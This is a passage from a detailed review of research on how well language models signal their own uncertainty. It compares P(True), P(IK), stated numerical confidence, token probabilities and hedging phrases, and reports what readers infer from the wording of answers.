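Stated confidence is text like the rest of the reply, so the model has a probability distribution over the numbers it could write. If it would write "90%" in six runs out of ten and "70%" in the other four, the user sees only one of these numbers and can't tell how likely the other was. P(True) avoids this problem because it comes directly from the token probabilities. Without log-probabilities, one can approximate P(True) by asking the true-or-false question several times and taking the share of "True" replies, as *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) does. With ten replies, the estimate can only move in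 steps of 0.1.

### P(True): judging a proposed answer

Kadavath and colleagues tested P(True) on base models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. The model answered a question. A second prompt showed it the question and its answer, and asked whether the answer was "(A) True" or "(B) False". P(True) is the probability of "(A)" divided by the sum of the probabilities of "(A)" and "(B)". If the model gives "(A)" a probability of 0.12 and "(B)" a probability of 0.68, P(True) is 0.12/0.80, or 0.15.

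The tasks were trivia, arithmetic, school maths, programming and guessing the last word of a passage. Self-evaluation almost always improved with model size. The largest model's answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were far more likely to be right than its answers overall. This gap grew with model size, so larger models had improved more at judging answers than at producing them.

Models had more trouble judging their own answers than answers written by people. The 52-billion-parameter model was well calibrated when it judged options from multiple-choice tests, except near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident. Without worked examples, its P(True) for its own answers was poorly calibrated and typically close to 0.5. A likely reason is that a model's wrong answers are ones it already finds plausible. Consistent with this, answers from smaller models were easier for models of every size to judge.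 Someone with access to two models may therefore do better by having the larger one check the smaller one's answers.

Adding 20 worked examples to the prompt made P(True) much better calibrated but improved its AUROC less. The examples therefore matter more for getting an accurate probability than for ranking answers.

Showing the model several of its own samples helped more. One prompt contains the question "Who was the third president of the United States?" and five "brainstormed" answers (James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Thomas Jefferson and George Washington). The model is then asked whether James Monroe is right. The samples improved performance on all the short-answer tasks but helped less with programs and worked maths solutions. Part of the gain may come from agreement among the samples, since the list includes Jefferson twice and Monroe once. Semantic entropy also uses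 this agreement, and it did better than P(True) in tests by Farquhar and colleagues.

Most users deal with post-trained models, whose probabilities are often too extreme. Kadavath and colleagues took a model trained with reinforcement learning and recomputed its probabilities at a temperature of 2.5, which largely corrected its calibration on three sets of questions. With two options, this adjustment lowers a probability of 0.99 to 0.86 and leaves the ranking of the answers unchanged. They warn that heavier reinforcement learning might distort the probabilities in ways that a single temperature can't fix.

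### P(IK): judging the question

To train P(IK), Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question at a temperature of 1 and graded them. If 20 were right, they added 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know" to the training set. They then trained the model, with a small extra output added, to predict these labels from the question alone. They also tried having the model write its confidence as a percentage before answering, but dropped the idea after seeing no major gains in early experiments.

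The table shows how the 52-billion-parameter classifier performed on five tasks. "Four tasks" means all of them except GSM8K, the school maths problems. A question counts as known if more than half of the model's sampled answers were right.

| Test questions | AUROC, trained on trivia only | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trained on trivia only | Brier score, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
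| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

Ranking carried over to new tasks to some extent, but calibration often did not. On LAMBADA, the classifier trained on trivia gave low scores to everything, so a threshold chosen on trivia would have rejected questions the model could answer. Its Brier score was 0.431, much worse than the 0.25 from always answering 0.5. The arithmetic result is probably less impressive than it looks, because the problems range from adding single digits to multiplying three-digit numbers, and the length of the numbers is a good clue to the difficulty.

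The same doubt applies to P(IK) in general, because a classifier can do well by recognising hard questions without detecting what this particular model knows. Kadavath and colleagues tested this with two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, trained on different text. A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the trivia questions that only A answered correctly and 0.408 on those that only B answered correctly. B's averages were 0.477 on its own questions and 0.409 on A's. P(IK) therefore partly reflects what the particular model knows, but the difference was only about six percentage points.

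They also trained each model to predict which questions the other would answer correctly. Model B predicted this for A as well as A did for itself, with an AUROC of 0.863 for both. Model A was somewhat worse than B at predicting B's correct answers, at 0.846 against 0.872. Most of the signal on trivia therefore seems to be about the question, which is the shortcut Seo and colleagues warned about.

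P(IK) did change sensibly when the prompt included relevant documents, although the classifier had been trained only on bare questions. The largest model's P(IK) for a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013 was 18%, and it rose to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame. Correct hints also raised P(IK) on maths problems, while hints from unrelated problems lowered it. Hints that led to a wrong answer raised it too, though less than correct ones did. A system that looks up documents could therefore use P(IK) to check whether a document is relevant, but not whether it is correct.

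### Two early verdicts on stated confidence

Most commercial services don't let users train a classifier on the model, and many don't return log-probabilities, so researchers turned to stated confidence. Two well-known studies from 2023 reached opposite conclusions about it.

Tian and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two versions of Claude and Llama 2 70B on three sets of factual questions. They compared stated confidence with the share of ten sampled answers that agreed on the most common one. In one version of the prompt, the model gave four guesses with a probability for each, and they scored the guess with the highest probability. These are the calibration errors (ECE) for GPT-4:

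| Score | TriviaQA | SciQ (school science) | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.078 | 0.219 | 0.445 |
| Stated confidence, one guess | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 |
| Stated confidence, four guesses | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.198 |

They concluded that stated confidence is usually better calibrated than the model's own probabilities, which they estimated from these samples. Asking for several guesses often helped, but step-by-step reasoning before the answer did not. The comparison for Claude was somewhat biased towards stated confidence, because the samples came from Claude's default setting, which drops less likely tokens and so makes answers agree more often.

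The results for ranking were more mixed. Tian and colleagues measured the area under the curve of accuracy against coverage, which, unlike AUROC, also rises when the model gets more answers right. On TriviaQA, agreement among samples did slightly better than one-guess stated confidence for GPT-4 (0.950 against 0.937) and clearly better for Llama 2 (0.865 against 0.793). On TruthfulQA, where samples often agree on a popular misconception, stated confidence did much better for GPT-4 (0.622 against 0.462).

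Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, found much less encouraging results. They tested five models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4, on eight datasets covering maths, common sense, law and ethics. The models nearly always stated confidences between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. The average AUROC was 0.513 for GPT-3 and 0.627 for GPT-4. When GPT-4 reasoned step by step on school maths problems, it got 93.6% right and stated 100% confidence every time. Its ECE was only 0.064, but its confidence could not help identify the errors because it was the same for every answer.

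For GPT-3.5, agreement among five sampled answers had an average AUROC of 0.730, while stated confidence after step-by-step reasoning had 0.564. But much of this advantage comes from the maths problems, where agreement scored 0.927, and it also depends on the prompt. When GPT-3.5 gave several guesses with probabilities, as in the study by Tian and colleagues, the AUROC of stated confidence rose to 0.652, and its ECE was slightly better than agreement's (0.178 against 0.187). Without the maths problems, the average AUROCs are 0.669 for several guesses and 0.681 for agreement, so the two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest on questions that don't need long working.

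Xiong and colleagues also compared stated confidence with token probabilities on GPT-3. With the several-guesses prompt, the average AUROC over five datasets was 0.542 for stated confidence and 0.625 for the probability of the answer's tokens. The token score was about three times as far above chance, which is 0.5, though they call the gap narrow.

### The same answer scored under different prompts

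Tian and colleagues sampled answers with a prompt that asked only for a guess, but took stated confidence from a prompt that asked for a guess and a probability. The difference between the two methods' scores could therefore come partly from the prompts and the answers they produced. Xiong and colleagues scored the same GPT-3 answers in both ways, but they did not test whether an answer's token probabilities would change under another prompt.

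Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested how much the prompt changes an answer's token score, which is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered questions from four datasets, giving 20 combinations of model and dataset. Each model gave its best guess and the probability that the guess was right. Kim and Kang then kept the answer, the stated confidence and the right-or-wrong label fixed, and computed the token score after different prompts.

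| Score | Average AUROC | Average ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.702 | 0.433 |
| Token score after the bare question | 0.568 | 0.309 |
| Token score in the prompt that produced the answer | 0.757 | 0.308 |

Stated confidence appears to rank answers much better than token probabilities when those probabilities are read after a bare question, but the opposite appears true when they are read in the original prompt. The token score had the higher AUROC in the original prompt in all 20 combinations. The better of the two signals changed in 13 combinations, and the 95% confidence intervals supported the change in 8 of those.

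The two token scores have almost the same ECE, but one tends to be too low and the other too high. The average score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 in the original prompt. If a model gets 45% of its answers right, the first is 0.30 too low and the second 0.28 too high. Which score is better calibrated therefore depends on how often the model is right. The original prompt gave the better calibration in eight of the ten combinations with accuracy above one half, and in none of the other ten. Under ECE, the choice of prompt also changed whether stated confidence or the token score looked better in eight of the 20 combinations, and the intervals supported all eight changes.

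Most of the change came from the instruction to give a short guess. Adding it to the bare question moved the token score's AUROC from 0.153 below that of stated confidence to 0.019 above it. Adding the request for a probability increased the lead to only 0.055. The instruction to give a short guess probably matters because chat models tend to answer a bare question in a full sentence. The probability that the reply starts with "Canberra" then depends partly on the model's style, not just on whether it has learned the capital of Australia. With multiple-choice questions, where even the simplest prompt asked for a single letter, the choice of prompt moved the AUROC gap by only 0.043 on average and never changed which signal was better.

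This explains part of the conflict between the 2023 studies. Xiong and colleagues read GPT-3's token probabilities in the prompt that produced the answer and, like Kim and Kang, found them better than stated confidence. Tian and colleagues used agreement among samples, which Kim and Kang did not test. The new results therefore don't show that Tian and colleagues were wrong, only that a comparison of this kind can favor either measure if the prompts differ.

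Kim and Kang saw the same shift in four larger models, with up to 72 billion parameters. They did not test closed models, long answers or models that reason before answering. Entropy comes from the same probabilities as their token score, so it should also depend on the prompt, though they didn't measure it.

### What stated confidence responds to

Kim and Kang also replaced the model's answer with either the dataset's reference answer or a plausible wrong answer that another model had given to the same question. They did not tell the model where the answer came from, and had it write only the probability.

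The right answer received only 0.056 more confidence on average. In 46% of the pairs, the two answers got the same number, and in 22% the wrong answer got the higher one. If we count ties as half, the model picked out the right answer 55% of the time. That is much closer to chance than the AUROC of 0.702 for the models' own answers, which compares answers to different questions. Stated confidence may therefore be a better sign of which questions are easy for the model than of which answer to a given question is right. It does depend partly on the answer, since an answer that belonged to a different question received only 0.183 on average.

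The model's confidence also depended on how the answer was worded. TriviaQA lists several accepted forms of each answer, and confidence was 0.114 higher for the reference form, which is usually the one the model would have used, than for the first alternative listed. On questions the model had answered wrongly, it gave its own answer 0.044 more confidence than another model's wrong answer, and about as much as the right answer. Asking a model to check someone else's text is therefore a different test from asking it to check its own answer, and needs a separate confidence threshold.

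Kim and Kang turned their results into a checklist for comparing stated confidence with token probabilities. The checklist is also useful for judging published comparisons.

| What to report | What they found |
|---|---|
| The prompt and settings that produced the answer | In the original prompt, an answer written there scored 0.187 higher than one written under another prompt |
| Whether the token score and the label both refer to the model's own answer | Scoring the reference answer instead lowered the token score by 0.458 in the original prompt |
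| The full prompt before the scored answer, and where the answer starts | Changing it moved the AUROC gap by 0.189 and the ECE gap by 0.287 |
| How the token score combines the probabilities | Using only the first token moved the gaps by 0.03 to 0.07 |
| The grading rule and answer format | Exact matching moved the ECE gap by 0.181 after the bare question, but by 0.005 in the original prompt |
| A ranking score, such as AUROC, next to ECE | The ECE result depended on accuracy |
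| The way of estimating ECE, including the bins | Other estimators moved the gap by at most 0.027 |
| Confidence intervals for the gap | 5 of the 13 changes in the better signal under AUROC could be noise |
| The source and exact wording of any supplied answer | Wording alone changed stated confidence by 0.114 |

For a system that scores its own answers, they recommend reading the token score in the prompt that produced the answer and choosing the threshold from scores read the same way. A threshold of 0.5, for example, would reject most answers if the score were read after a bare question, but accept most of them if it were read in the original prompt.

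### Stated confidence in reasoning models

Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, which could expose reasons to doubt the answer. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six open reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same four 32-billion-parameter models. Each model rated its confidence on a ten-level scale from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". In 33 of 36 comparisons, the reasoning model had a better ECE, Brier score and AUROC. The table shows three of the pairs on TriviaQA, where reasoning barely changed accuracy.

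| Ordinary model → reasoning model | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 → R1-Distill-Qwen | 0.129 → 0.042 | 0.769 → 0.782 |
| GLM-4 → GLM-Z1 | 0.084 → 0.029 | 0.675 → 0.777 |
| EXAONE-3.5 → EXAONE-Deep | 0.130 → 0.104 | 0.749 → 0.763 |

Calibration improved in all three pairs, but only GLM got much better at giving its correct answers higher confidence than its wrong ones. On difficult non-mathematical questions from SuperGPQA, a graduate-level test, all the reasoning models had AUROCs between 0.54 and 0.60, so their stated confidence was little better than chance at telling the two apart.

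The published tables list identical results in all 16 columns for two different models, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode. One set is probably a copying error, so one of the six models should probably not count. Leaving out either one still gives 27 wins in 30 comparisons. But the duplication casts doubt on Qwen3's results, which would have been the cleanest test of whether reasoning itself helps, because Qwen3 can run with or without it.

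Yoon and colleagues have other evidence that the reasoning matters. When they stopped the models partway through and asked for an answer and a confidence, the reasoning models' calibration improved steadily as the reasoning went on, while the ordinary models did not show this trend. Removing passages where a model tried alternatives or went back on a step made calibration worse. Ordinary models also improved when the prompt included examples of this style of reasoning. However, three of the reasoning models rarely reasoned about their confidence unless the researchers forced them to, so someone who only asks for a number may get a worse one.

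Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, found less favourable results when they tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini on five datasets. The models often stated confidences above 85% for wrong answers, and they became more overconfident when allowed to reason for longer.

The first of these results is compatible with Yoon and colleagues' comparison of reasoning models with ordinary ones, because a reasoning model can be less overconfident than its ordinary version and still be too sure of its errors. The effect of longer reasoning is harder to reconcile with their findings. Selection may partly explain it. Longer reasoning corrects some errors, and if the model was less sure of those, its average confidence in the remaining errors will be higher even if its confidence on each question stays the same.

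Mei and colleagues also tried a second pass, in which a model read the first chain of reasoning, looked for flaws and gave a new confidence estimate. Calibration improved for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but got worse for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a second pass is worth testing but may not help.

Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025) found in *Thinking Out Loud* that training on reasoning improved the calibration of stated confidence on reasoning tasks, but the models answered "I don't know" significantly less often on factual questions. A user who relies on the model to decline when it lacks a fact could be worse off with a reasoning model, even if its stated confidence is better calibrated.

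Newer models still rarely state a low probability. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled ten responses per question from three open models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, on a set of maths problems. Fewer than 5% of the responses had a stated confidence below 0.5, and stated confidence was high even for wrong answers. Developers can train a model to use more of the scale, but users of a finished model are limited to the few values it gives.

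Token probabilities are also nearly always high once a reasoning model has written out its reasoning, as Kumaran's tests showed, so they aren't the better choice for these models.

### How closely stated and internal scores agree

If a model's stated confidence were a report of its token probabilities, the two should rise and fall together. Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense (2026), in *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues*, tested this on translations from English into five languages by Aya23 and Llama3-70B, in which people had marked the errors. Each model rated its own translations piece by piece, in a separate conversation that did not reveal where they came from. The researchers then compared the ratings with the probability and entropy of the tokens.

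The two kinds of score were almost unrelated. Their Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two scores put the words in the same order and 0 if the orders have nothing in common, was at most 0.19 for any combination of model, language and rating method. Even so, the two detected errors about equally well. For Aya23, both entropy and a numerical rating of each word had an average F1 of 0.13, compared with 0.04 for random guessing. For Llama3-70B, entropy reached 0.13 and the best ratings reached 0.17. Entropy was better calibrated for both models.

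Two features of the test probably lowered the correlation. Aya23 nearly always gave a multiple of 0.2 as its rating, so many words were tied. Translation also often allows several synonyms, which raises entropy even though all of them are correct. Questions with one short answer may therefore show a higher correlation.

The low correlation means that the two scores Marashian and colleagues used don't measure the same thing, so a word that gets a high rating can still have high entropy. It doesn't mean that one of the scores is useless, because two scores that are each only weakly related to the errors can easily be unrelated to each other.

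## Reading hedging words as a sign of uncertainty

How much users can rely on hedges depends on whether hedged answers are wrong more often, whether the hedges match the model's intrinsic confidence, and whether readers interpret them correctly. These conditions don't always hold together. Suppose a model replies that the capital of Australia is "probably Sydney" and names Sydney in seven out of ten samples. The hedge matches the model's intrinsic confidence, and a reader who takes "probably" to mean about 70% has understood it correctly, but the capital is Canberra. "Probably" is a useful warning only if answers containing it are wrong more often than answers without it.

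### Turning a phrase into a number

To test hedges, researchers first have to put them on a scale, for example by measuring how sure each phrase sounds to people. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) defines the decisiveness of a statement as the probability a reader would give it, judging only by the reply. The researchers had a language model estimate this probability and compared its estimates with a survey in which people assigned probabilities to common phrases. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) repeats the comparison, using Gemini 2.0 Flash for the estimates and 110 sentences for each phrase.

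| Phrase | Median human rating | Middle half of ratings | Judge's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 0.95 | 0.90–0.98 | 0.93 |
| Highly likely | 0.90 | 0.80–0.95 | 0.90 |
| We believe | 0.75 | 0.65–0.85 | 0.75 |
| Probably | 0.70 | 0.60–0.75 | 0.68 |
| About even | 0.50 | 0.50–0.50 | 0.55 |
| Unlikely | 0.20 | 0.10–0.30 | 0.20 |

The averages agree closely, but averaging over 110 sentences hides errors on individual sentences. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) tested the same judge on 800 texts that people had rated, and the correlation was only 0.68. People also disagree with one another. A quarter of them rated "we believe" at 0.65 or lower, and another quarter rated it at 0.85 or higher.

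Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, collected a much wider range of phrases. They had four chat models write hedged replies, paid people to rate 10,000 of them from 0 to 100, and trained a small model to predict the ratings. Its typical error was about 7 points, compared with 14 for GPT-5 with a simple prompt. But they had first discarded ratings too far from the average for the intended level of confidence, which left 12,762 of 50,000. The small model therefore predicts the ratings of readers who already agreed, and any particular reader's rating could be much further from its prediction. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) also uses these ratings, but gives them to several language models as a guide and combines the models' scores.

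The other way to score a hedge is by how the model uses it, regardless of how people interpret it. The score can be the share of replies containing the phrase that are right, or the model's average intrinsic confidence in those replies. Suppose a model writes "perhaps" in ten replies, eight of which are right, and on average 90% of further samples agree with each reply. "Perhaps" then scores 0.8 for accuracy and 0.9 for intrinsic confidence, even if most people would take it to mean a 50% chance. Such a score can show that a model uses a word consistently but unusually. Ordinary readers can't use this method because they have no graded or resampled answers from which to compute the score.

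### Whether hedged answers are wrong more often

Assistants rarely hedge unless someone asks them to. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) put 284 multiple-choice questions to nine models from 2023, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and three sizes of LLaMA-2. With a plain prompt, only 5% of the answers contained any expression of certainty or doubt. Yona and colleagues found no hedges at all in short factual answers from five GPT and Gemini models, although some of those answers changed from sample to sample. A missing hedge is therefore weak evidence that a model knows the answer.

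When Zhou and colleagues asked models to express certainty or doubt, the share of answers that did so rose to 65%. Across all the prompts except the plain one, 20% of answers had a phrase of certainty, such as "I'm 100% certain", and 14% had a hedge. Hedges did predict errors. Hedged answers were right 32% of the time and answers with a phrase of certainty 53% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. If we pool these averages and rank answers only by which kind of phrase they contain, the AUROC is about 0.60.

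Tao and colleagues report AUROCs for newer models. They scored the hedges in replies to a plain question and in replies to a prompt that told the model to hedge when uncertain. They compared these scores with stated confidence, with a score based on the meanings of several sampled replies and, for the open model gpt-oss-120b, with perplexity.

| Model and signal | SimpleQA | NQ-Open | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
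| GPT-5 mini, hedges with a plain prompt | 0.759 | 0.543 | 0.567 |
| GPT-5 mini, hedges on request | 0.808 | 0.602 | 0.665 |
| GPT-5 mini, stated confidence | 0.808 | 0.739 | 0.791 |
| GPT-5 mini, several samples | 0.726 | 0.708 | 0.808 |
| gpt-oss-120b, hedges with a plain prompt | 0.474 | 0.634 | 0.679 |
| gpt-oss-120b, hedges on request | 0.562 | 0.684 | 0.715 |
| gpt-oss-120b, stated confidence | 0.734 | 0.711 | 0.739 |
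| gpt-oss-120b, several samples | 0.780 | 0.680 | 0.775 |
| gpt-oss-120b, perplexity | 0.712 | 0.718 | 0.811 |

Asking for hedges helped every time, but asking for a numerical confidence ranked the answers better in five of the six comparisons and equally well in the sixth. On NQ-Open and PopQA, the requested hedges were better calibrated than the stated confidence for both models. For GPT-5 mini on NQ-Open, for example, the ECE was 0.211 for hedges and 0.322 for stated confidence. When only the text is available, asking for a number is still the better way to pick out the least reliable answers.

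The 0.759 for GPT-5 mini with a plain prompt probably overstates how well its hedges signal wrong answers. SimpleQA is a very hard set of factual questions, on which this model gets about 20% right, and Tao and colleagues count a refusal as an answer with zero confidence. A model that refused half of the questions it would otherwise get wrong, and answered all the others without hedging, would have an AUROC of 0.75. On the two easier datasets, where there is less reason to refuse, GPT-5 mini's score was close to chance.

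Hedges might predict errors better if each phrase had its own score for each model. Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, using seven models and seven datasets. They gave each phrase a confidence equal to the accuracy of the training answers that contained it, then applied these values to new questions. The average expected calibration error (ECE) was 8% when the new questions came from the same dataset and 18% when they came from a different one. Stated confidence had an ECE of 17%.

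This makes phrases look better than numbers as long as the topic stays the same, but the comparison gave phrases an advantage because their values came from graded answers on the same dataset, while the numbers were used exactly as the models wrote them. Even uninformative phrases would get a low ECE if they were all assigned the dataset's overall accuracy, and the phrases' values did rise and fall with that accuracy (average correlation 0.76). The order of the phrases hardly carried over between datasets (average rank correlation 0.21), so a phrase that accompanied the most accurate answers on one dataset could easily rank in the middle on another.

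### Whether hedges match intrinsic confidence

A hedge could still be an honest report of the model's state even if it's a poor guide to errors. Yona and colleagues proposed the measure that later studies use. They sample 20 more answers and take the share that don't contradict the original answer as the model's intrinsic confidence. The score for each statement is

faithfulness = 1 − |decisiveness − intrinsic confidence|

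and a longer reply gets the average over its statements. If every sample supports an answer and the model says "probably" (0.70), the score is 0.70. A plain statement with an intrinsic confidence of 0.70 gets the same score, so the measure penalizes needless hedging as much as missing hedges.

The average of these scores would be misleadingly high for a model that is usually confident and never hedges. Yona and colleagues therefore sort the answers into ten bands of intrinsic confidence, from 0 to 1, and give each band equal weight. They call the result conditional mean faithful generation, or cMFG. A model that never hedges gets 0.5.

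With a standard prompt, the five models scored between 0.52 and 0.57. When told to hedge if uncertain, Gemini Ultra scored 0.70 and GPT-4 scored 0.63, both on PopQA, and every other score stayed below 0.60. The models often hedged when they were confident and answered plainly when they weren't.

*MetaFaith* extended the test to 16 models and 10 datasets. Average cMFG ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 without instructions, and from 0.50 to 0.62 with the best simple prompt for each dataset. The researchers then wrote "metacognitive" prompts, which tell the model that it is very good at sensing its own confidence and give examples of hedges. On PopQA, four models scored between 0.51 and 0.60 with a simple request to hedge, and between 0.63 and 0.75 with the metacognitive prompts. The largest improvement reported in the study was 61%, and people preferred the replies from the metacognitive prompts to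 those from the simple request in 83% of comparisons. Prompts that left out the talk of self-awareness still achieved more than half of the improvement for each model, with scores of 0.60 to 0.69.

These gains do not necessarily show better self-knowledge. Both papers treat 0.5 as the score of a model whose wording is unrelated to its confidence, but that is true only if the wording stays at the extremes of decisiveness. If a model puts "probably" in front of every answer, its decisiveness is always 0.70. With intrinsic confidence spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average gap between the two is 0.29 and the cMFG is 0.71. With the same spread, a model that always said "about even" would get 0.75, as much as the best of the four models on PopQA. Neither model's hedges would distinguish its confident answers from its unconfident ones. A rise from 0.57 to 0.75 could therefore mean that a model hedges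 at the right moments, or only that it hedges more.

Correlation is a better test because a model that always hedges to the same degree can't produce one. Yona and colleagues plotted decisiveness against intrinsic confidence for two of their best combinations of model and prompt and found a weak relationship. Models' numerical ratings of their own confidence also correlate weakly with their token probabilities. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found an average correlation of 0.135 across 30 models.

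### Letting the model define its own words

All these faithfulness scores assume that a model should use hedges the way people do. But a model might say "perhaps" only when it is nearly certain, and the word would still be informative to anyone who knew that. Liu and Cohan tested this possibility on 11 datasets with 13 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-32B.

They define the marker internal confidence of a phrase as the average intrinsic confidence of the sentences that contain it:

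MIC = (1/S) Σ conf(s)

Here S is the number of sentences in which a given model uses the phrase on a given dataset, and conf(s) is the intrinsic confidence of sentence s. The estimate of conf(s) is the average score of 20 more sampled replies. A judge model compares each reply with the sentence and scores it 1 if it supports the sentence, 0 if it contradicts it, and 0.5 if it does neither. With 14 supporting replies, 4 neutral ones and 2 contradictions, conf(s) is 16/20, or 0.8.

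The models were instructed in the system prompt to convey their uncertainty by "precisely hedging" each answer, with at most one hedge per sentence, so the results describe how models hedge when asked to. Liu and Cohan kept hedging phrases that appeared at least ten times and treated sentences without a hedge as a separate category alongside these phrases.

They then used each phrase's average to predict the intrinsic confidence of new sentences containing it. The average error was 0.08 to 0.16 on new questions from the same dataset and 0.12 to 0.29 on other datasets. They also checked whether the phrases kept the same order across datasets. The table shows seven of the 13 models.

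| Model | Error, same dataset | Error, other datasets | Rank correlation | Rank correlation without unhedged sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| GPT-5 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
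| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.18 |

An error of about 0.1 matters because the phrases' averages are close together. Within a dataset, their standard deviation was typically 8% to 29% of their mean, depending on the model. The figures for Qwen3-32B illustrate this. PopQA contains questions about people and works that are often obscure, SciQ contains school science questions, and the HaluEval task is to spot hallucinations.

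| Phrase | PopQA | SciQ | HaluEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probably | 0.66 | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| Likely | 0.63 | 0.96 | 0.66 |
| Might | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.46 |
| Possibly | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.24 |

On PopQA, "probably" and "possibly" differ in confidence by 0.16, which is about as much as confidence varies between individual sentences using the same word. The topic affects confidence more than the choice of word does. Qwen3-32B is much more confident when it says "possibly" about school science than when it says "probably" about an obscure film. A program that accepted "probably" and rejected "possibly" would therefore often reject the science claim and accept the less confident film claim. The words are more informative on HaluEval, where the gap is 0.43.

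Much of the stable order that the high rank correlations seem to show in models' phrases is just the contrast between hedging and not hedging. Without the unhedged sentences, the correlation for Qwen3-32B falls from 0.88 to 0.27. One item can have this much influence when there are few phrases. Suppose a model uses four hedges, and their order on one dataset has no relation to their order on another. If unhedged sentences rank first on both, including them raises the rank correlation from 0 to 0.5. Removing the unhedged sentences lowered the correlation for 11 of the 13 models, and the two exceptions, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama 3.3 70B, are not the two most capable. For most models, it is safer to rely on whether a sentence contains a hedge than on which hedge it contains.

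Liu and Cohan also tested four models with a metacognitive prompt from the *MetaFaith* line of work. The phrases' averages moved even closer together. For Llama 3.1 8B, their standard deviation dropped from 29% of the mean to 13%. This is consistent with such prompts making models hedge more evenly across all their answers, but doesn't prove it.

Some of the noise comes from counting words that don't express doubt. In one example, GPT-5 wrote that colder oceans are "often" more hostile to algae, and the software counted "often" as a hedge. But "often" can describe how frequently something happens, and a model can be entirely sure of a statement that contains it.

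Even if a model always used each hedging word for the same level of uncertainty, its hedges would not reveal errors that it repeats in every sample. A model that hedges only when its answers vary between samples would state those errors without a hedge.

### What readers make of the wording

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well people can judge from an answer's wording whether it is right. Their 301 participants each read 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 had answered multiple-choice questions on many school and professional subjects, and a version of GPT-4o had answered trivia questions. The participants couldn't see the models' token probabilities.

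In the first experiment, the models explained their answers in their usual style. The researchers computed the models' confidence from token probabilities, and it ranked right answers above wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. The readers' estimates reached only 0.59 to 0.60. The probabilities contained information that could have helped the readers, but the explanations didn't convey it.

Readers also thought the multiple-choice answers were more accurate than they were. GPT-3.5 was right on 55% of these questions and PaLM 2 on 50%, but readers often gave high estimates to answers that were much less likely to be right. The choice of questions probably made this overestimate larger. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions to cover all levels of model confidence, so the set had more hard questions than the original test, and a reader who expected the models' usual accuracy would have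 been too optimistic. The choice of questions doesn't explain why readers were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

In the second experiment, the researchers had the models begin with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and varied the length of their explanations. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. A third version gave only the answer and the statement of confidence. Readers gave the lowest estimates for "not sure" and the highest for "sure". They also trusted longer explanations more, although the extra text didn't help them spot errors. Their average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. Both figures are low partly because the researchers had assigned the wording without regard to the model's confidence.

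To test the effect of matching wording, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the participants' estimates for cases where the wording happened to match the token probabilities, such as "not sure" with a low probability. For all three models, participants overestimated the model less and were better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. The researchers selected these cases from existing data and tuned the cut-offs between the three phrases, though they report that the exact values made little difference. Better wording helped participants see when a model was likely to be wrong, but it didn't improve their own answers to the multiple-choice questions, because most of them didn't know the right answer either.

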